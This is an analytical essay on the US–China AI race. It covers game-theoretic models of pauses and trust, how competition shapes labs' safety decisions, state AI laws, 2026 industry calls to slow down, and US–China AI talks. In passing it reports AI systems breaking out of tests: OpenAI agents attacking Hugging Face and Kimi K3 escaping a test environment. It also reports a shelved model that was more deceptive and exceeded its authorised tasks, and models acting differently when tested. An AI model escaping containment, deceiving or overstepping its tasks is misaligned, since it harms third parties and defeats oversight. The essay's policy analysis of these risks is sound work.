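A real moratorium is easy to model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both countries get 0. A country that builds it alone causes doom with probability p and loses D. Otherwise it wins W, which here means the full value of winning. Building alone is a bad bet when pD is larger than (1 − p)W, or:

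p > 1/(1 + D/W)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the moratorium is stable only when the chance of doom is above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. With the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, doom would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good for the moratorium to be stable, compared with 1.6 in their own model.

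This formula does not include the value of losing to the other country. Fear of a Chinese victory gives an American official a reason to build superintelligence only if the official doubts that China will refrain from building it.

### How much trust a country needs

In the first model's example, accelerating always gains a country 1.2, and it adds the cost c only if the rival would otherwise have been careful. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, it does better by being careful itself when q × c is greater than 1.2. At a cost of 2, it must be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful, and at a cost of 12, more than 10 per cent sure. At a cost below 1.2, it does better by accelerating even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

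Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two countries need little trust to refrain from racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, the main belief of racing's supporters, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a more decisive advantage would also give a rival more reason to attack before the project is finished, make a loss of control worse, and make it easier for the few people in charge to end democracy at home.

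In the paper's model, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its cooperative rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which by the usual convention would make cooperation the better choice in every case.) The paper concludes that methods of checking an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

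That conclusion depends almost entirely on the gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose and did not measure. If the payoffs were 9 for racing alone and 8 for mutual racing, the situation would still be a trust game, but each country would have to be 89 per cent sure that the other would hold back. In their own example of how trust can fail, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

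The danger to democracy is also a weaker deterrent than the dangers of war and of losing control. A weaker democracy would harm citizens, but the officials or executives who would control the system might see it as a benefit. The other two dangers give leaders in both countries a more personal reason to hold back.

### What a lead is worth

A large lead makes restraint easier for the leader and harder for the follower. Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2 in the model of Roussel and colleagues, with their other numbers unchanged). The leader then pauses, even if its rival races, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower has little chance of winning if it is careful, so it keeps racing until a catastrophe is 3.6 times as bad. Between these two values, the leader pauses while the follower races, an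 outcome the paper calls Subversion. Above 3.6 both pause, and a mutual race is no longer stable. A clear leader could therefore bring about a pause with less fear of catastrophe than two equal rivals would need.

How long could the leader afford to wait alone? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a follower that is six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes longer than six months. If u is the ratio of learning to own research at the start, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by:

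(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the multiplier is 1. If learning from the leader provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, the multiplier is 2, and a six-month lead allows a one-year pause. Gan took the six-month lead and 12-month pause from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and inferred that learning must provide about 81 per cent of progress. The one-year pause is therefore an assumption rather than a result. Such learning is plausible, though, since Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

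In the same scenario, a catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance if both countries race. A one-year pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29 per cent, and a one-year pause by both cuts it to 27 per cent. Nearly all the benefit of the first year comes from the leader's own pause. A two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, but the leader could not pause for that long alone without being overtaken. These percentages assume a 75 per cent chance of disaster from one unrestrained country, which is a very gloomy guess, so comparing them is more useful than relying on their exact values.

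A pause also becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. Both countries go on adding chips, which Gan assumes will double their compute every six months, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. A leader with enough time to react in the first year might therefore not have enough in the third.

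### What each country can see

In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. In newer models where competitors can react to each other, that knowledge usually makes the race less dangerous, because a competitor that sees its rival stop can stop too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. With moderate trust, a firm that finds out faster loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so increasing transparency may make early stopping less likely before making it more likely. With very little trust, the firms race regardless of how much they can see.

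*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up and slow down at will while safety knowledge improves steadily. The firms race when the danger is low, and keep pace with safety knowledge when it is high, without needing an agreement. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about companies, but they suggest that the results may apply to the United States and China.

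If a country can tell whether its rival has stopped racing, it can hold back too, but learning how strong the rival is can tempt a country that is only just behind to cut corners. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model will also learn a good deal about the data centre.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other, so a fast and open race could be more stable. Brundage replies that speed itself leads countries and companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast,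 and governments that fear losing have little reason to be open.

### What the models assume

All these models treat each competitor as a single player. But American companies race one another as well as China, and most of their spending would probably have happened without Chinese competition. A Chinese promise to slow down would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing. Washington would have to restrain them, as it briefly did with Anthropic in June. Governments are also divided internally and change after elections. A president with two years left may care less about a punishment that would come after the term ends.

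Most of the models also assume that the race ends when one country finishes. The 7 per cent risk in the two-year mutual pause that Gan describes depends on the danger ending for both countries when the first completes its development. If the second country carries on and faces its own dangers, the risk is 79 per cent. The assumption also affects how much more first place is worth than second. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, or if the second country could copy the first within months, second place would be worth nearly as much as first. With prizes of 10 and 9, accelerating would gain only 0.2, and a small shared danger would be enough to make restraint stable.

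Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack a rival's AI project to prevent a knockout blow that was never technically possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is growing. But their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and international summits from 2023 to 2025, which show little about how the leaders of either country weigh that fear against the risk of defeat.

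The models usually assign both countries the same beliefs and prizes, which hides how one country can cause a race by itself. Suppose the United States values coming first at 10 and second at 4, because it is betting on having the best model, while China values them at 10 and 9, because it cares more about using AI widely. Both put the shared cost of the danger at 1. Accelerating gains the United States 1.2, which is more than that cost, so it races whatever China does. China would prefer that neither raced, but once the United States is racing, the danger exists anyway and China gains 0.2 by joining in. Both end up worse off than if they had held back. More trust would not prevent this race, because the United States would want to accelerate even if it were certain that China would hold back. For the United States to hold back, its officials would have to expect less from coming first, fear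 the danger more, or face a penalty for racing.

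## What competition does to safety decisions

Competition has probably cut the time some companies spend testing new models, and it has weakened at least one company's safety promises. In most documented cases, the rival was another American company, not a Chinese one. Companies have also held models back during the race, and three states have passed safety laws despite warnings that such laws would help China. By late 2026, the heads of the leading American companies supported limits that would slow all their companies together.

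### How racing could make AI less safe

Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A company that fears falling behind can therefore save time by testing less, moving people and computing power from safety research to capabilities, and telling outsiders less about what it finds. It can also lobby against rules that would slow it down. If developers disagree about which systems are safe, the least cautious one may determine how much risk everyone faces.

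Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. No government is known to have made that choice, and most of the evidence so far concerns companies and smaller risks.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People who knew about the shorter tests blamed competition, and the newspaper listed Meta, Google and xAI as OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. This is probably true, but automated tests are better at measuring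 known dangers than at finding new ones.

OpenAI was under pressure from Google again in December 2025. After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". The Wall Street Journal reported that the company went ahead with GPT-5.2 although some employees wanted more time to improve it. They may have wanted that time to make the model's answers better rather than to test its safety.

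The clearest case of Chinese competition affecting an American lab is from January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model led Altman to promise that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later. But it had said in December that the model would come out around the end of January, so DeepSeek may have affected what Altman said more than when the model was released.

### Money, staff and secrecy

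Frontier companies don't regularly publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of spending is falling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, but gives no number.

The best-known broken promise dates from 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up a much smaller team that explained and promoted the company's mission, and called this a routine reorganisation. During the code red, Altman put off work on advertising and shopping tools, which suggests that safety is not always cut first.

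There is better evidence of secrecy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some research papers for six months so that competitors could not use them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without one. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for other developers, including Chinese ones, to train their models on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, but it also gives outside researchers less to study.

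Rivals sometimes share what they know about safety. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. A year later, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The large developers have safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will use. Three of these frameworks allow the company to do less if other developers do less. The companies revise the documents often, so the table gives the version each summary is based on.

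| Company and version | What could trigger a change | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements, if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold off on some safeguards that do little good unless the whole industry uses them |
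| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competitors press ahead | Keep developing; it promises to delay only if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that plans cyberattacks, a company prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. The danger is that every company will use a less careful one to justify lowering its own standards. OpenAI's clause limits this danger by requiring it to stay more careful than its rival, so two companies with the same rule could not keep dropping below each other's standards. Their standards could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer, which might have no such rule.

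OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause. The closest thing to a recorded use came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is unusually direct evidence because a company named competition as a reason for weakening a promise, though its closest competitors at the time were American.

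A Chinese model could well trigger the next change. An American company with a clause like OpenAI's could plausibly cite the Z.ai model that alarmed two House committees in November.

### Models that companies held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

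OpenAI therefore gave up several weeks at the frontier while Anthropic and Google were competing for the same customers. Anthropic had likewise kept Mythos Preview from general release in April. These cases show that companies under competitive pressure sometimes hold models back, but they don't show that the pressure is weak. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the company had its reputation to protect after the Hugging Face attack.

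Competition can improve safety when customers or employees care about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that its own standards are far too low.

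### State laws and the race argument

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025, despite industry warnings about China.

| Law | Takes effect | Some of what it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
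| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are milder than some earlier proposals. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Companies opposed both bills for several stated reasons, including competition with China, so it is hard to tell how much the race influenced the changes.

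The companies have since moved closer to the states. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the main requirements of all three laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further by calling for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer, and would let states keep control of matters such as child safety. A company gives up much less by accepting a rule that also binds its American rivals, and such a rule removes the pressure from those rivals even if it does not bind Chinese developers.

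In September the main sponsors of the three laws asked the companies to do more than the laws required. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to slow down were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and warned that AI able to build its successors could make loss of control more likely.

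On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their explanation that "intense competitive pressure" discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories know this pressure first-hand, although employees may also find it easier to blame competition than their own managers.

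Amodei's September essay was more urgent. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

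He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help where such agreements would be legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September call. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. *Top AI builders are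 telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total at most 12 weeks.

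The six-week delay is more substantial, since it is about a fifth of the average American lead over China. But Anthropic decided on it after releasing a very strong model, and a company that was behind might have found it much harder to delay.

### Objections in Washington

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, replied that companies that want to slow down can do so, and that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

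Sacks is right that companies can do more alone than they often suggest, as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's shelved model show. But his advice doesn't address the problem the employees described, which is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Liability doesn't solve it either, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and he would still let companies be sued if they obeyed the new rules.

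Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises an objection related to the charge of regulatory capture. He agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. A limit that slowed every company equally would keep Anthropic in front. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, however, could let followers narrow the gap, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

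Trump's answer in September was mainly about China. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to act. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with the executives. Amodei notes, however, that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

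### What safety rules cost in the race

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out how much safety rules would help China. He estimated that the testing required by bills like SB 53 would cost a company about $25 million a year. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. On these estimates, if America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

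If the effective computing power behind the best models grows tenfold a year, an extra cost of 2 per cent sets a company back by about three days. Alexander also considers what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low and ten such rules followed. Ten successive cost increases of 10 per cent would cut a tenfold lead to about 3.9 times, a delay of five months.

The estimate depends heavily on the price of training. If a run cost $1 billion instead of $25 billion, and compliance still cost $250 million, the rules would add 25 per cent to the cost of the run and delay the company by about five weeks. But companies also spend heavily on research and on running their models, so compliance would be a much smaller share of their total spending.

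Alexander's estimate of a tenfold American lead in computing power may also be too high. The large clusters that Epoch AI could identify in 2025 gave a ratio of about five to one. Sources also disagree on whether the lead will grow or shrink. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Chinese chips were falling further behind, while Alexander cites a projection that large sales of advanced American chips could cut the lead to about two to one. A smaller lead hardly changes how far the rules would set America back, but it leaves less room for mistakes. By the same conversion, a drop from a tenfold to a twofold lead would set America back more than eight months. Alexander finds it odd that Sacks fought safety rules by citing the race while trying to loosen the chip controls.

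A more serious problem is that Alexander treats delay as a monetary cost, but extra chips can't recover the time a finished model spends waiting for approval. If every American model had to wait 60 days, the average lead, measured by release date, would shrink from seven months to five. It would not shrink further with each new model as long as work on the next one could continue during the wait.

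Amodei's proposed wait would slow that work. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. Keeping it out of research for 14 days would delay the next model by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 15. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be seven days and 45. Over six generations, those 45-day delays would add up to about nine months. That is longer than the average lead, so the 90-day rule would erase the lead unless China slowed down too or had less to copy. The rule would therefore cause much longer delays during an intelligence explosion, when it is supposed to matter, than in ordinary times.

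Alexander's estimate is sound for the state laws, which mostly require companies to test and report. It doesn't cover the limits that Amodei proposed a year later, and Alexander expected that stricter rules might one day slow America substantially. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer on China is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, chiefly tighter chip controls.

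Safety rules may also help a country compete. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, which should make spying harder. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should care about what AI earns minus the losses from accidents. Suppose AI is worth 10 a year to each of two countries. The first loses 4 a year to accidents, while the second starts a year later but loses only 2. The second catches up in total net gains four years after the first starts. This argument works for accidents that a country can survive and learn from, but not if the first mover loses control of a superintelligence, because the second would suffer too.

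### Can a lead be spent on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger of AI is a reason for America to race. With a large enough lead, he wrote, the country could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

If Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, a month of safety work on a nearly superintelligent model could be worth more than a year of work on a weak one. It would then make sense to save a pause until the models are good enough to learn from.

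Rendall and colleagues reply that nothing ensures America would use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, even though it wants "global AI dominance". This is slightly too harsh, since the government tests frontier models and has supported outside evaluators. But no law or official plan specifies how large a lead is enough, or who would decide to start using it that way.

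America may be seven months ahead of China, but its best company may be only weeks ahead of the next American one. If the leader stopped for seven months, its American rivals would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Only the leading companies acting together, or a government that could restrain all of them, could use the national lead to slow down for safety. A plan to win the race for the sake of safety therefore needs much of the regulation that people often oppose for fear of losing the race.

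The temptation to keep going would also be greatest near the end of the race. A company whose research speed had just doubled would lose more progress with each week of pausing than ever before, and officials would have little time to check whether China was close behind. On a smaller scale, Anthropic gave up part of its lead with its six-week delay, when the stakes were much lower.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

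The best evidence that competition lowers safety standards comes from people inside the companies. OpenAI's testers blamed competition for their short deadlines, Kaplan gave it as a reason for dropping a promise, and more than 1,200 employees signed a letter about it. The same pressure could plausibly have made released models more dangerous, but this has not been established. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so it points to weak containment rather than a lack of testing. No public evidence shows that OpenAI would have built a stronger barrier if it had had more time.

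Every frontier company has rivals, so nobody can compare these companies with one that has none. As competition grew, so did models' capabilities, public concern and the companies' safety efforts. A company may shorten tests because its tools have improved, or delay a release because the model performs poorly. Executives have reason to blame competitors for unpopular choices, and people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues.

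China's effect on safety decisions is even harder to isolate. Its developers offer cheap alternatives and give American companies an argument against regulation, but there is little public evidence that a company shortened a particular safety test because of a Chinese model. Evaluators with employee-like access could learn more by recording each test's planned and actual length, and which rival had just released a model when the plan changed.

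## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to American officials, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country has agreed to limit what its companies build. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, but their governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a warning.

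### The talks under Biden

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress in November 2024, when they met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change, since neither country is known to have planned otherwise. It also didn't cover AI that advises the person making the decision, for example by judging whether a radar signal is a missile. But both governments included the affirmation in their own accounts of the meeting, which is not true of everything that followed.

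### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. Shortly before the visit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The summit opened new channels for consultation. Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the channels would achieve much.

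China also had trade reasons to keep talking. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Talks about AI help with that even if they never make AI safer.

At least part of the talks in July was about a dispute. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters later reported.

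In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. They held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

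With trade negotiators in charge, the AI talks are led by senior leaders who already meet often, but tariff disputes could disrupt the talks. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks because Washington had sold weapons to Taiwan, and it could easily suspend the AI talks too.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments, which are nearly identical apart from these details:

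| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for warnings | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term, but Beijing kept calling it AI in its own documents. The difference is mostly cosmetic, though someone who reads only the American version could easily think the two countries had opened talks about artificial superintelligence.

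The dialogue's stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". AI is seventh of eight items in the Chinese list. Xinhua added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi was more cautious and said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

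The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua.

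### How the incident channel might work

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent has said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. The country whose model caused the trouble would therefore make the call. Several things remain undefined:

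- The White House did not define an incident. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, but China has not publicly accepted that threshold.
- Neither government has explained what a warning must contain.
- As of 17 November, neither had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why such a channel could be useful. If OpenAI's models had got into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and even New York's upcoming 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident could be far too long.

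Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should call. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of a test environment in Britain, where British people were running it. The Chinese government may have had nothing to report until the British told someone. It would know even less about a criminal in a third country who had downloaded the model.

Governments may also prefer to stay silent, because a warning tells the rival that a company has lost control of its model and hints at what the model can do. The government receiving a warning would need some way to judge whether it was true, since a government that had used AI to break into a network on purpose could call the attack an accident.

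Washington and Moscow were slow to deal with some of these problems. They agreed on their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on a list of events to report, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

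The AI channel does not seem to be operating yet. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent was still saying he hoped to build it with China, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He did not say which tests he meant. An exchange could cover, for example, how to check whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Methods are easier to share than results, because a rival can learn how strong a model is from its test scores but mostly not from a description of the test. Some methods are also sensitive, such as those for checking whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

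On 16 November, at the start of the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The change took effect on the day the leaders met. Also on 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", Yicai reported.

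Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They also had Iran, farm exports and Taiwan to discuss. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention military AI, the dialogue, the incident channel or testing.

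Bessent gave a much fuller account on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

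Taken literally, the first version would prohibit a drone that chooses its own target, while the other two would allow it as long as a person had ordered the campaign. The narrower meaning is far more likely, because the Pentagon's policy does not ban autonomous weapons and the American government refused to rule them out in its dispute with Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether China agreed to any of the three. Bessent may have been describing a promise that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have inferred a lot from Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Until Beijing confirms the arrangement, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

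BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described one. It also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

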